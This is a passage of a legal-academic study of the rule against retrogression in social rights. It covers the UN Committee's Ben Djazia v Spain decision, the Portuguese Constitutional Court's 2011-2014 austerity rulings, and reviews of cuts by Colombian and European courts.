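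Ireland began cutting public spending in 2008, but the Committee did not examine the country until 2015. By then three governments had held office and the leading party had changed, so the delegation had to answer for some decisions made by earlier governments. The Committee recommended that Ireland phase out its austerity measures and revoke those that disproportionately affected disadvantaged children. Warwick accepts that campaigners could use these findings at home, but some children had lived with the cuts for seven years by the time the Committee made them.

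The delay also makes the time limit in the 2012 letter easier to satisfy. If a government cuts a benefit and restores it seven years later, just before the Committee reviews the country, Warwick expects the Committee to class the cut as temporary and see little point in examining it closely.

Britain's case was similar. The Committee had last reported on Britain in 2009, so its June 2016 examination was its first chance to review the austerity measures (UK Human Rights Blog 2016). The next examination came in February 2025.

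These gaps will probably not shrink soon. The Committee reviewed 13 states in 2024, according to GI-ESCR's *2024 Yearbook of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to review all 172 parties to the Covenant. In September 2024, 33 reports awaited review and another 54 states were late with their periodic reports. A UN funding shortage had also forced the cancellation of the working groups that prepare the lists of issues. In February 2026 the Committee examined four states, and UN Geneva (2026) reported that recent sessions had been shorter than planned and that future ones were uncertain.

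### *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain*

The Committee applied the doctrine most carefully in its decision on a dispute over a rented room, *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2017).

Mohamed Ben Djazia began renting a room in a Madrid flat in July 1998. He married Naouel Bellili in 2009, and they had two children there. Between 1999 and 2011 he applied for public housing 13 times without success. His unemployment benefit ended in June 2012, and the family could no longer pay the rent. The landlady had already told them she would not renew the lease, which expired that August. They stayed because they had no income and nowhere else to go, and she sued.

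In May 2013 a Madrid court ordered the family's eviction. Under Spanish law, tenants facing eviction in such proceedings could argue only about payment of the rent, and judges had no clear power to delay an eviction until a family had somewhere to live. The judge asked social services to say within 20 days how they would protect the family, but the Committee found no record of a timely response. The court postponed the eviction more than once, and opposition from neighbours and activists delayed it by a few more weeks.

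The eviction took place on 3 October 2013, with the help of the municipal police. Ben Djazia had begun to receive a minimum income allowance and offered to pay for the room, but he and the landlady could not agree. The family, with children aged about one and three, spent ten days in an emergency shelter and four days in their car before an acquaintance took them in.

The Committee accepted that the eviction was lawful and that the landlady had legitimate reasons for it. But it held that evicting a family with nowhere to go violated the right to housing unless Spain convincingly showed that it had taken all reasonable measures, to the maximum of its available resources. Spain had an even greater duty to justify the outcome because small children were involved. Spain offered four main arguments.

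| Spain's argument | The Committee's answer |
|---|---|
| This was a private dispute between landlady and tenant. | The state makes the law on tenancies and must protect tenants' rights. |
| Ben Djazia had made little effort to find work or a home. | Spain did not show that he had failed any condition for public housing that officials had told him about. |
| Madrid receives about 8,000 applications a year for about 260 public homes. | Spain did not show that it was using its resources under a plan for those in greatest need, or explain why Madrid had sold public housing. |
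| The city could have placed Bellili and the children in a women's shelter and Ben Djazia in a homeless shelter. | This would have split up a family that the state had a duty to protect, and Spain did not explain why it had no other option. |

Retrogression became relevant with the third argument. In 2013 Madrid's regional housing agency sold 2,935 homes and other properties to a private company for €201 million, saying the sale was to balance the budget. GI-ESCR's *Tenants' right to adequate housing is recognized by the UN Committee* puts the regional agency's total stock at 20,600 and reports that the city's own agency sold 1,860 of its 4,700 homes. At 260 allocations a year, the regional sale alone equalled more than eleven years' supply. The comparison is rough, because occupied homes would not have been available to new families, but it makes Spain's appeal to scarcity much less convincing.

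The Committee held that a state may sometimes take deliberately retrogressive measures if it passes the older test, and that in a severe crisis it must also meet the conditions in the 2012 letter. The Committee thus treated the letter as an addition to the older test, a point Pillay had left unclear.

The Committee then decided the question on necessity alone. It found that Spain had not convincingly explained why it needed to reduce the stock of public housing just when the crisis was increasing demand. It did not consider whether the sale of a home can be temporary, or whether anyone had consulted the tenants. The Committee knew that the agency wanted to balance its budget, but Spain had not shown that the sale was the most suitable way to realise the Covenant's rights. This supports the stricter reading of necessity, under which a deficit matters only for its effects on rights.

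The Committee found that Spain had violated the right to housing by letting the family be evicted without guaranteeing them another home, not by the sale itself. The unexplained sale was one reason the Committee rejected Spain's defence that it lacked the means. Even so, Warwick considers this a more rigorous application of the doctrine than any before it, and described it on the Oxford Human Rights Hub as the Committee's strongest finding of non-retrogression up to then.

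If the family still lacked adequate housing, Spain had to consult them and provide public housing or some other adequate solution. It also had to compensate them and cover their legal costs. More generally, the Committee told Spain to let tenants ask a judge to consider the consequences of an eviction, and to make social services act on court decisions. Evictions of people without means should go ahead only after genuine consultation and once the state has done everything it can to find them another home. Spain also had to draw up a housing plan for people on low incomes, with a budget and deadlines. None of the recommendations dealt with selling public housing.

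### Complaints since 2017

Few complaints get as far as a decision on the merits. GI-ESCR's yearbook counts 171 decisions by the end of 2024. Only 21 were on the merits, and the Committee found a violation in 18 of those. The total of 171 may be too high, since the yearbook's year-by-year table adds up to 144. Around nine in ten decisions concerned Spain, and most were about housing.

The Committee's 2024 merits decisions concerned families in Italy and Spain who faced eviction from homes they had no legal title to, and Sami people in Finland whose land the state had opened to mineral exploration without their consent. Such claimants have little need for the retrogression doctrine. The Committee already treats forced eviction as incompatible with the Covenant unless the state can justify it, so a family can shift the burden of proof to the state without showing that a public programme has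 shrunk. According to GI-ESCR, when the Committee looks closely at a restriction on a right, its approach resembles proportionality analysis.

Complaints about benefit cuts would test the doctrine better, but they have almost disappeared. The Committee's most detailed list of conditions, in General Comment 19, is for the right to social security, yet all ten decisions the yearbook lists on that right date from 2015 to 2018. *Ben Djazia* therefore still seems to be the fullest application of the doctrine to an individual complaint.

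### Concluding observations since 2024

In 2025 the Committee returned to British austerity and asked for an independent assessment of the cumulative effect of the measures introduced since 2010, with attention to disadvantaged groups and regional differences. It also urged the government to reverse the harm to services such as social care, housing and legal aid, and to assess and mitigate the effects of its current budget tightening. In these three requests, reproduced in the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 23*, the Committee did not use the word "retrogressive" or ask the government to justify a particular cut.

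These requests go further than the test in one respect, because the Committee asks for the damage to be reversed before the government has had a chance to justify it. But the test places the burden of proof on the state, and here the government only has to study the effects of its cuts. The test also requires a state to examine the alternatives before it cuts, whereas this assessment would come some fifteen years after the first cuts. The Committee had already asked for one in 2016.

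The Committee's recommendation on social security comes closer to the doctrine, referring the government to General Comment 19 (Equality and Human Rights Commission, *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 41*, 2025). The government must report by 31 March 2027 on three matters, including the austerity assessment and social security (Equality and Human Rights Commission, *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 70*).

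The Committee will then grade the progress on each recommendation. One possible grade is "lack of sufficient information to make an assessment", which Belgium received in 2024 for a recommendation on domestic workers. The Committee asked Belgium for more information. In the follow-up procedure, a state that fails to supply the evidence receives another request, whereas under a burden of persuasion it would lose.

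Later in 2025 the Committee addressed the issue that its recommendations in *Ben Djazia* had left out, this time in the Netherlands. It asked the government to invest more in social housing and keep it available for the long term, including by regulating its sale and conversion, according to The Shift's *CESCR Recommendations Netherlands* (2025). The Shift, a housing rights group, had raised the point in its own submission. Again the request concerns future policy and does not require the government to justify past sales.

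### Ten versions and four models

The Committee has never settled what the doctrine is for, which is part of the problem. Some of the doctrine's ten versions differ only in a phrase, but others imply different ideas of what the rule does, as Warwick's four models show. The sale in Madrid shows how much the choice between these ideas matters.

| Model | What the rule against retrogression is | What Spain would have to answer |
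|---|---|---|
| Component | A name for failing to progress quickly and effectively | Was the right to housing still advancing as fast as Spain's means allowed? |
| Corollary | Roughly the opposite of the duty to progress | Why did people have less access to public housing than before? |
| Composite | A combination of several Covenant duties | Did the sale also respect duties such as non-discrimination and the full use of resources? |
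| Un-coupled | A new obligation that the Covenant's articles do not fully explain | Did Spain meet every condition the Committee has set, whether or not an article supports it? |

If Spain had proved that it spent the €201 million on rent subsidies, and that these housed more poor families than the sold homes could have, it would probably have had a complete defence under the component model, because the right to housing would have advanced. Under the un-coupled model, Spain might still have lost because it had consulted nobody. It could then have replied that it never agreed to a duty to consult, since the Covenant does not contain one.

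In his 2025 essay, Warwick describes several harms that follow from this. It is often unclear whether the rule permits a state measure that damages social rights, which makes the rule less credible and harder to enforce. The Committee has no fixed purpose to guide it when it drafts a new general comment. It is hard to tell where the rule ends and other duties begin, and regional human rights courts that might borrow the rule can't be sure what they would be borrowing. Officials who want to comply don't know which version the Committee will apply to them.

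Warwick argues that these harms occur but does not measure them. A clearer doctrine alone would not have brought Ireland to Geneva any sooner, since the shortage of time and money would remain. But the unclear doctrine makes that shortage worse, because the Committee has to spend some of its six hours working out what to ask.

A flexible doctrine also has advantages. The Committee has to apply it to 172 countries and to rights as different as pensions and cultural life, and conditions written for social security may fit a mining permit badly. *Ben Djazia* suggests that applying the conditions selectively can work. The Committee chose the one that Spain had most obviously failed to meet and dealt with the matter in two paragraphs. Warwick himself took the case as a sign that some simplification makes the doctrine more usable. When the Committee examines a country, simply asking it to reverse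 the harm also avoids a long argument about whether the government acted deliberately.

This flexibility mainly helps the reviewers, though. Claimants and finance ministries have to prepare their evidence in advance, and the British recommendations suggest that the burden of proof can disappear under a loose approach. It seems better to let the conditions vary by right while keeping the rule's purpose and the state's duty to justify retrogression the same for all rights.

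In 2019 Warwick asked the Committee to rationalise the doctrine, state it clearly and make it practicable, and he admitted that these aims can conflict. A test short enough for a six-hour examination has to leave out conditions that protect people. The Committee could reduce the conflict by applying most of the test in the written stage. In every list of issues, it could ask the state for its largest cuts since the last examination, the alternatives it considered at the time, and its evidence that those alternatives would have harmed people's rights more.

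## Portugal's Constitutional Court and the austerity budgets, 2011 to 2014

Between 2012 and 2014, Portugal's Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) struck down cuts to public pay, pensions and benefits that the government had made to reduce its deficit. The judges made the state justify the cuts, as the Covenant test would, but they relied mainly on the Portuguese constitutional principles of equality, proportionality and legitimate expectations, and hardly at all on retrogression. In *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny* (2015), three of the court's law clerks reviewed twelve of the rulings and found that the judges also did not base their decisions to strike down laws on particular rights, such as the right to social security.

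Equality here means that the state must share public burdens fairly, so it needs a reason for taking money from one group and sparing another. The principle of legitimate expectations protects people who have relied on what the state did or promised, such as a woman who retired because the law fixed her pension at a certain amount. The clerks think judges who disagreed about what each social right requires could agree more easily on principles this general. Parliament could also amend an article on pensions much more easily than a principle like equality.

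The first cuts came in 2010, before Portugal asked for help. In May 2011 the government agreed a loan of 78 billion euros with the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, together known as the Troika. The Troika paid in instalments and checked Portugal's progress before each one. Unemployment rose from 7.6 per cent in 2008 to 16.2 per cent in 2013.

The President, the Ombudsman or a tenth of the members of parliament can ask the court to review a law without a lawsuit. Only the President can request review of a budget before it takes effect, and President Aníbal Cavaco Silva did not do so for the budgets of 2011 to 2013. The court therefore ruled on each of them after the government had begun carrying it out.

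### When the court forbids going backwards

The Constitutional Court came closest to a rule against retrogression in *Acórdão n.º 39/84*, its 1984 judgment on the national health service. Parliament had created the service by law in 1979, as article 64 of the constitution required. In 1982 the government repealed 46 of the law's 65 articles in a decree about district health offices. The decree's long preamble did not mention the repeal, which the judges called more or less "clandestine".

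One possible defence was that nobody had lost anything, because the law had barely begun to operate. The judges called this absurd. The service already existed in law, and the government could not justify abolishing it by its own failure to build it. In the Covenant's terms, the judges recognised that a normative step back could occur without an empirical one.

But the judgment depended on an unusually specific instruction in the constitution. The judges pointed out that it required a national health service but not a national housing service. If parliament had never created the health service, the state would have breached the constitution by omission, so abolishing it put the state back in breach. That reasoning doesn't protect a benefit that parliament was free not to introduce.

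In Ruling 101/92 the court seemed to go further and confine the ban on social retrogression to laws that damage acquired rights in a way that also violates legitimate expectations. It gave its fullest account in Ruling 509/2002, on the bill that raised the age limit for the guaranteed minimum income. The judges wrote that parliament has very little freedom to retreat where the constitution contains a precise order to legislate. Elsewhere, they wrote, the ban applies only in extreme cases, because voters must be able to replace one government's policies with another's. Miranda and Alexandrino (2014), in *As grandes decisões dos Tribunais Constitucionais Europeus*, read this as a refusal to recognise an independent principle that would operate automatically.

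The court still found the bill unconstitutional because it left some young adults without the minimum they needed for a dignified existence, a right the judges derived from human dignity. Raising the age limit was a clear normative step back, but the court decided the case on whether people kept that minimum. Parliament rewrote the bill and passed it in 2003.

The judges kept to this position in Ruling 187/2013. The 2013 budget took a 5 per cent contribution from sickness benefits and 6 per cent from unemployment benefits. According to the translation in *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny*, the court wrote that "one may not doubt the reversibility of concrete rights". But it added that even in an economic emergency, the state must spare the essential core of the minimum guarantees that legislation already provides. The court struck down the contribution because it applied even to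 people already on the lowest benefit the law allowed.

Tessari's *O princípio da vedação ao retrocesso social* argues that the financial crisis led both the court and the constitutional scholar J. J. Gomes Canotilho to change their positions in similar ways. The dates don't fit this explanation well for the court, which had already limited the ban on retrogression to extreme cases in 2002, before the bailout. The 1984 judgment was also never as broad as its reputation suggests. At most, the crisis gave the judges many opportunities to extend the ban, which they did not take.

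### Proportional equality

The judges used equality instead, and their test for it had become stricter over the years. In the 1980s, according to Pereira's *Igualdade e proporcionalidade* (2013), the court asked only whether a difference in treatment was arbitrary, meaning that it had no sufficient reason. In 1990 the judges described this as a limit they placed on their own power, so that they would condemn only flagrant and intolerable inequality.

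In 1993 Portugal's Constitutional Court adopted a second formula, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had introduced in 1980. Under this formula, the court compares how differently the law treats two groups with how different the groups really are. For example, the owners of a block of flats have a sufficient reason to charge the top floor more for the lift, because the top floor uses it most. But charging the top floor ten times as much as everyone else would be unfair despite that reason.

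Judges in the pay cases called this proportional equality, which had rarely mattered before the crisis. Pereira found that in the great majority of cases where the court announced the stricter test, it either upheld the law or found that the law lacked even a sufficient reason. The pay cases were different because the government clearly had a sufficient reason.

### The pay cuts of 2011 and 2012

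The 2011 budget cut the pay of state employees who earned more than 1,500 euros a month. The cuts rose with salary from 3.5 to 10 per cent and averaged about 5 per cent. Opposition members of parliament challenged the cuts, but the court upheld them in Ruling 396/2011.

The judges treated the cuts as temporary, based on the government's budget report, although they expected them to last several years. They then held that the constitution guarantees a right to be paid but not a particular amount. The remaining questions were equality and legitimate expectations. On equality, they accepted that people paid from public funds are not in the same position as other citizens, and that the state can ask somewhat more of them when it has to reduce spending quickly.

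The opposition could argue that higher taxes would have raised the same money from everyone, but the court said it had no power to decide whether tax rises and spending cuts have equivalent effects. It let the cuts stand because nobody could give a definitive answer, which gave Parliament the benefit of the doubt. If the state had borne the burden of persuasion, that doubt would have counted against the cuts.

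The new government elected in June 2011 kept these cuts and added another. Portuguese employees normally receive 14 monthly payments a year, including a holiday payment around June and a Christmas payment around November. The 2012 budget withheld both extra payments from public employees and pensioners who received more than 1,100 euros a month, and part of them from those who received between 600 and 1,100. The government planned to do this for three years, according to Expatica's *Portuguese court strikes down rescue pay cuts*.

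In Ruling 353/2012 the court declared the new cut unconstitutional. It accepted that the cut was effective and quick, and that the state could still treat public employees somewhat worse than private-sector ones. But more than a year had passed since the first cuts, and the judges expected proof that a further cut was the least painful measure available, or the only one. The government had argued that public employees earned more and had safer jobs, but the judges found that it had not shown this, and that these differences would not have been enough to justify the cut anyway.

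The judges concluded that the extra sacrifice had no equivalent among other citizens, even those with high incomes from other sources. They added that the state could have looked for other ways to reduce the deficit, in both its spending and its revenue. These alternatives strengthened the court's central finding, which was that the inequality had become excessive.

### A ruling that let the cut stand

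The court declared the cut unconstitutional but allowed it to continue for the rest of 2012. The constitution lets the judges limit the effects of a ruling, and they did not want to endanger the year's deficit target. The 2012 budget was also already at an advanced stage when the court ruled on 5 July, according to a European Court of Human Rights judgment published on BAILII, a case-law database. Eurofound's *Constitutional Court to rule on controversial budget* reports that the extra payments had to resume in 2013.

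This is hard to reconcile with the ruling. By July most people had probably already missed their holiday pay, and repaying it would have meant finding money at short notice. But the Christmas payment was not due until November. The judges had just decided that the deficit could not justify so large an inequality, yet they allowed it to continue for four more months because of the deficit. The best defence is that a sudden budget gap might have delayed the next loan instalment, which would have hurt public employees too.

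An employee on 1,200 euros a month earns 16,800 euros a year over 14 payments. The 2011 cuts did not affect her because her pay was below 1,500 euros a month. The table compares her with a senior official in the 10 per cent band, assuming the 10 per cent cut applied to every payment.

| Budget | Cuts | Employee on 1,200 | Official in the 10% band | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3.5 to 10% above 1,500 | None | 10% | Upheld |
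| 2012 | The same, plus both extra payments | 2,400 (14.3%) | 22.9% | Extra cut unconstitutional, but applied for the year |
| 2013 | The same, plus holiday pay only | 1,200 (7.1%) | 16.4% | Extra cut struck down; holiday pay due in full |

In their request, opposition members claimed that some people would lose about a quarter of their annual income for at least two years running (reproduced in Tribunal Constitucional 2012). The official's loss in 2012 was close to that figure. The employee lost a smaller share, but she had not faced the cuts before and had less to spare. She never recovered the 2,400 euros because the court suspended the effects of its ruling.

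### Four measures out of nine

For 2013 the government raised income tax sharply for everybody and withheld only the holiday payment from public employees. Those earning 600 to 1,100 euros a month received a holiday payment of 1,320 euros minus 1.2 times their monthly pay, so someone earning 600 got the full 600, someone earning 850 got 300, and someone earning 1,100 got nothing.

This time the President was among those who asked for a review, although he came from the main governing party. In his request, set out in the Tribunal Constitucional's *Acórdão n.º 187/2013* (2013), he argued that the cut was in substance a tax that only some citizens paid. He also disputed the argument that officials' job security justified the cut, because a famous performer or athlete on a one-year contract may earn more than an official does in many years, and because the cuts had also hit teachers on temporary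 contracts. He acknowledged that the government had reduced the inequality since 2012, but asked whether it had done enough.

The judges treated the cut as a decision by the state as an employer, rejecting the view that it was a tax, but still found that it breached equality. Their main point, which the Italian commentator Butturini also emphasises, was the cumulative effect of losing holiday pay on top of the earlier cuts. The general tax rise did not help the government's case, because private employees paid it too, so the gap between public and private employees stayed the same.

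In April 2013 the court struck down four of the nine measures before it, according to JURIST's *Portugal court finds provisions of 2013 budget unconstitutional* (2013). Mondaq's *The Constitucional Decision on the 2013 State Budget* lists the four. The list of the other five below groups the changes to the income tax code together.

| Measure in the 2013 budget | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
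| No holiday pay for public employees | Struck down | Proportional equality |
| No holiday pay under teaching and research contracts | Struck down | Proportional equality |
| Pensioners above 1,100 lose 90% of holiday pay | Struck down | Proportional equality, and their inability to change their plans |
| Contribution from sickness and unemployment benefits | Struck down | No protection for the lowest benefits |
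| Pay cuts of 3.5 to 10% continue | Upheld | Accepted in 2011 and still within limits |
| Lower overtime pay for public employees | Upheld | Overtime is irregular, so nobody can rely on it |
| Solidarity contribution from pensions above 1,350 | Upheld | Temporary, and the money stays in the pension system |
| Income surtax of 3.5% | Upheld | Temporary, and income tax as a whole stayed progressive |
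| Fewer tax brackets, a surcharge on top incomes, smaller deductions | Upheld | Parliament may choose how progressive the tax is |

The court's rulings gave a finance ministry little guidance for planning cuts. In 2011 the court accepted that top officials could lose 10 per cent of their pay while private employees lost nothing. Two years later it rejected a 7.1 per cent cut for somebody on 1,200 euros. The difference makes sense if low pay and the length of the sacrifice both count, but the judges set no percentage limit and didn't explain how much weight either factor should have.

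The pension measures also show that the size of a loss did not determine whether the court allowed it. A pensioner on 3,000 euros a month paid a solidarity contribution of 3.5 per cent on the first 1,800 euros and 16 per cent on the rest, or 255 euros a month. Even counting only twelve payments, that is 3,060 euros a year, more than the 2,700 she would have lost in holiday pay. The court struck down the holiday pay cut but upheld the contribution as an exceptional way of financing social security by people who had a special relationship with it. *Brief notes to the Judgment of the Constitutional Court no. º 187/2013* reports that many members of the court disagreed, and argues that the contribution was partly unconstitutional.

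### Legitimate expectations

In the pension part of the 2012 and 2013 rulings, the court added that a worker can at least in theory find a better job, retrain or emigrate. A pensioner has already made the main choices of her life expecting the state to pay what it owes her. The same cut therefore defeats a stronger expectation for a pensioner.

Expectations matter less if people could see the change coming. In June 2010 parliament introduced a tax rate of 45 per cent on annual incomes above 150,000 euros and applied it to the whole of that year. The court upheld this in Ruling 399/2010, reasoning that taxpayers could have expected a rise given the economic situation and the political debate, and that the need for sound public finances outweighed their interest in avoiding one.

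Ruling 474/2013 concerned a bill that would place public employees in a "requalification" scheme if their agencies were reorganised or lost funding, or if they needed new skills. The state could dismiss them if it found no suitable post within 12 months. The judges found the grounds for dismissal too vague. They also held that long-serving employees could legitimately expect to keep their jobs unless they were at fault.

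Part of this expectation came from the government, which had defended the pay cuts by saying that public employees had safer jobs than other workers. It now wanted to remove that security and keep the cuts. The government did not explain in the bill what public interest could justify this.

The government lost again in December 2013, this time before a unanimous court, in Ruling 862/2013. It had proposed to cut pensions already in payment by 10 per cent to bring the old scheme for public employees closer to general social security. The cut applied to pensions above 600 euros, according to Agence Europe's *New cut in austerity programme* (2013). The government argued that the scheme was unsustainable. The judges replied that the state had caused this by closing the scheme to new staff, whose contributions would have paid for current pensions, and that society as a whole should bear the cost.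 They held that a cut to pensions in payment could be justified only as part of a general, structural and carefully studied reform, and that this one was simply a quick saving.

Two other 2013 rulings went mostly the government's way. In Ruling 602/2013, the judges allowed the new Labour Code to halve the extra payment for overtime and abolish the rest period that came with it, because overtime still paid better than ordinary hours. They struck down other parts of the code, as Eurofound's *Court rules some austerity measures to be unconstitutional* reports. In Ruling 794/2013, they allowed the government to lengthen the public working week from 35 hours to 40 without raising pay.

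The longer week reduced hourly pay by 12.5 per cent, which the court acknowledged was a real pay cut. The reduction was nearly as large as the 14.3 per cent that the employee on 1,200 euros lost in 2012. But the longer week narrowed the gap between public and private employees instead of widening it, and citizens gained from longer opening hours. The court was therefore looking at more than how much a claimant had lost.

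### What the court accepted as temporary

Portugal left its bailout programme in May 2014, and the government wanted some of the savings to last. The 2014 budget replaced the pay cuts in force since 2011 with new ones of 2.5 to 12 per cent on pay above 675 euros. In their request to the court, reproduced in Tribunal Constitucional (2014), opposition members complained that the cuts now reached wages close to the minimum wage. The court struck the cuts down at the end of May in Ruling 413/2014, reasoning that some of these wages were so low that any reduction did more harm than one would expect from the percentage.

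As in 2012, the judges limited the effects of the ruling, so the state kept what it had saved in the first five months. They struck down the contribution from sickness and unemployment benefits a second time, although the government had exempted the lowest benefits. Protecting the lowest benefits was therefore necessary but not enough to make the cut constitutional, at least when it affected people who had already lost income through illness or unemployment.

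The government responded with a bill that reinstated the 2011 cuts, reduced them by 20 per cent in 2015 and promised to phase them out by 2018. The highest-paid officials would lose 10 per cent of their pay in 2014 and 8 per cent in 2015, but the bill did not fix the figures for later years. In Ruling 574/2014 the court allowed the cuts for 2014 and 2015, while Portugal was still under the European Union's excessive deficit procedure. It rejected them for 2016 to 2018, when it could no longer regard them as a temporary response to an emergency.

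The government also cited its obligations to the European Union. The judges accepted that these bound Portugal to reduce its deficit, but held that Portugal could still choose how to do so and that its choice had to respect the constitution. The UN Committee took a similar position two years later in its statement on loans.

Two pension rulings from 2014 show how much the time limit mattered. In Ruling 572/2014, the court again upheld the solidarity contribution, which took 52.50 euros a month from a monthly pension of 1,500 euros and was due to end that December. In Ruling 575/2014, it rejected a permanent replacement that would have taken only 30 euros from the same pension. The government had presented the replacement as a lasting reform for the sake of younger generations, but the judges saw it as another quick saving, partly because it lowered the rates much more for high pensions than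 for modest ones.

### The budget gap and the charge of overreach

The April 2013 ruling cost the government about 1.5 billion euros in planned savings, according to JURIST, though a newspaper headline in European Sources Online's *Portugal court rules against austerity* gives 1.35 billion. These savings were annual, so comparing them with the 78 billion euro loan, which covered several years, understates the ruling's effect. The prime minister, Pedro Passos Coelho, held urgent talks on the budget.

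On 1 July the finance minister, Vítor Gaspar, resigned. Hanek and Gallo (2015), in *Constitutional Change through Euro Crisis Law*, report that in his letter he blamed the court's rulings for undermining his credibility, but also mentioned his growing isolation in the cabinet. The foreign minister then resigned over the choice of Gaspar's successor, and the interest rate on government debt rose sharply before the coalition partners reconciled. The rulings contributed to the crisis, but the coalition was also divided over tax and growth.

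Ministers criticised the court openly, and scholars published one collection of essays against it and another in its defence. The critics have a stronger case than the court's defenders sometimes allow. In 2011 the judges admitted that they could not compare the effects of spending cuts and tax rises, yet in 2012 they counted the existence of alternatives against the government. The government then chose one of the largest tax rises in the country's history as its alternative. The judges did not order it, but after their ruling a private-sector employee on 1,200 euros paid more tax, and voters could not hold the judges responsible.

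The court's defenders replied that reviewing laws was its job. *O control xudicial das políticas de austeridade* (2013) quotes one such statement from the debate, that the constitution "is not suspended". The government prepares the budget, parliament approves it, the President asks for a review if he has doubts, and the court checks it. Hanek and Gallo record the countercharge that ministers who attacked the judges were themselves disregarding the separation of powers. Pureza and Ferreira, in *Neoliberalismo e resistência constitucional*, describe the dispute as a conflict between the rule of law and a permanent state of exception.

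The court's record is more moderate than either side's language suggests. *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny* emphasises that the judges upheld much of the austerity legislation and often deferred to parliament. It was written by people who worked for the court, so one would expect sympathy, but the measures the court upheld in the 2013 budget support its account. The paper also says the judges took the country's financial distress into account, whereas Pereira thinks they decided the first three pay cases as they would have in normal times, without any theory of how a constitution works in a crisis. Both can be right, because the judges used the emergency as a reason for accepting temporary cuts but never explained when an emergency begins or ends. Warwick found the same gap in the UN Committee's 2012 letter.

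Time probably explains the apparent contradiction between the 2011 and 2012 rulings. A government that has to act within weeks can't compare every option, so it is fair to give it the benefit of the doubt. A year later it has had time to compare them, so it is reasonable to ask for the results. The charge of overreach seems strongest against the 2013 ruling on holiday pay, where the government had halved the inequality for many employees and the court still could not specify a limit. It seems weakest against the unanimous ruling on pensions and the protection of people on the lowest benefits.

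In June 2014 some members of parliament from Madeira proposed amending the constitution to turn the court into a section of the Supreme Court. Neither governing party supported the idea, and Hanek and Gallo doubt that it was a reaction to the austerity rulings.

### The rulings measured against the Covenant

The Portuguese judges asked several of the questions that the Covenant test contains, and left others out.

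| Covenant condition | The Portuguese court's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the state | Parliament had the benefit of the doubt in 2011; from 2012 the government had to show why further cuts were needed |
| Justified by the Covenant rights as a whole | Not required; reducing the deficit was a sufficient aim |
| Full use of available resources | No separate test, though the court mentioned raising revenue in 2012 |
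| Careful examination of alternatives | The court asked whether alternatives existed, seldom whether anyone had studied them |
| Necessary and proportionate | Yes, but mainly applied to the inequality between groups |
| Temporary | Yes, and often decisive |
| Participation of affected groups | Played no visible part |
| Independent national review | The court provided it |
| No unreasonable impact on acquired benefits | Covered by legitimate expectations, most strongly for pensioners |
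| No discrimination | Central, but between public and private incomes |
| Protection of the minimum core | Yes, in 2002 and 2013 |

The largest difference is that the Portuguese judges mostly compared public employees' position with that of private employees, rather than with public employees' own earlier position. If the government had taken 14.3 per cent of every employee's pay, the argument about unequal sacrifice would not have applied, although the cut might have conflicted with the constitution's rules on progressive taxation. Under the Covenant, the government would still have had to justify so large a loss if it reduced people's enjoyment of their rights.

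The deficit would also have been a weaker justification under the Covenant test. On the strict reading of the 2012 letter, the government would have had to show that the alternatives, such as closing hospitals, would have harmed people's rights more. The court accepted early on that the state needed to save money, and examined only how it had distributed the losses. However, the UN Committee has no clear reason to protect a senior official's salary as such. It would be more concerned about the employee on 1,200 euros, and more still about someone living on the minimum unemployment benefit.

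The Portuguese court was arguably more exact than the Committee on time limits. Ruling on a single bill before its cuts took effect, the court treated the cuts for 2015 differently from those for 2016. It also had two powers that the Committee lacks. It could annul a law for everyone, and it could find a violation but let the state keep the money, as it did in 2012 and 2014.

The Portuguese rulings offer the least guidance on the participation condition. According to Hanek and Gallo, the government negotiated the terms of the bailout before the June 2011 election, with little public discussion. Public employees and pensioners had opponents of the cuts in parliament and could go on strike, but neither was a substitute for seeing the options while they were still open. Under General Comment 19, the government would have had to account for this limited participation with every pension cut that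 followed.

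## How other courts have reviewed austerity cuts

Portugal's Constitutional Court found the 2012 budget's cut to holiday and Christmas payments unconstitutional but let the state keep that year's savings, so two pensioners complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Da Conceição Mateus and Santos Januário v. Portugal* (2013), that court unanimously rejected their complaint as manifestly ill-founded. The two courts reached opposite results on the same cut mainly because the Constitutional Court demanded more justification from the government.

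Colombia's Constitutional Court demands the most justification for cuts, at least on paper, and the European Court of Human Rights demands the least.

### Colombia's presumption against retreat

Article 93 of Colombia's constitution requires judges to interpret constitutional rights in line with the human rights treaties the country has ratified. The Constitutional Court therefore relies on the Covenant and the UN Committee's general comments when it reviews statutes, and it can annul a law that fails the retrogression test. The court summarised that test in ruling C-271 of 2021. Judges presume that a step back is unconstitutional, no step back may go below a right's minimum content, and the authorities must give reasons that could justify it.

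The court explained how this works in ruling C-038 of 2004, which upheld weaker protection against dismissal. Congress had passed Law 789 in 2002 to create jobs. The law moved the start of night work from 6 pm to 10 pm, so people working those hours lost their night premium. It also cut the premium for Sundays and holidays from 100 to 75 per cent of normal pay, reduced compensation for unfair dismissal, and let employers pay apprentices less than the minimum wage.

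The law's defenders argued that nobody had lost an acquired right. The Corte Constitucional agreed that workers who had not yet been dismissed had only an expectation of the old compensation. It also accepted that parliament may override such expectations, because otherwise lawmakers could never reform labour law. But it held that the duty to make progress is a separate limit on parliament. Once the law has reached a certain level of protection, the authorities must show "imperious reasons" for lowering it.

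The judges then had to decide how closely to examine those reasons, because economists disagreed about them. The government argued that rigid wages and costly dismissals kept firms from hiring. Critics replied that lower pay would reduce spending and make unemployment worse. The court decided to accept Congress's economic theory unless it was manifestly unreasonable. It would check more strictly whether Congress had studied the measures carefully, whether it had considered alternatives and found none that was equally effective and less harmful, and whether the loss to workers was excessive compared with the gain in jobs.

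Congress had plenty of evidence on file. Unemployment was 16 per cent, and 61 per cent of urban jobs were informal. The government forecast that the reform would create 160,000 jobs a year, and its planning department attributed 52,600 of these to the lower premiums and 78,900 to cheaper dismissal. In a study, the national audit office forecast about 200,000 jobs in total instead of 600,000, and expected them to be more precarious. The judges found the justification sufficient because Congress had set out its reasoning and debated it, and they did not try to decide which forecast was right.

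The state therefore had to produce extensive evidence but had only a light burden of persuasion on economic questions. This resembles the compromise on facts and judgements suggested earlier for the UN Committee. It also shows that a "strict" test can leave parliament considerable discretion.

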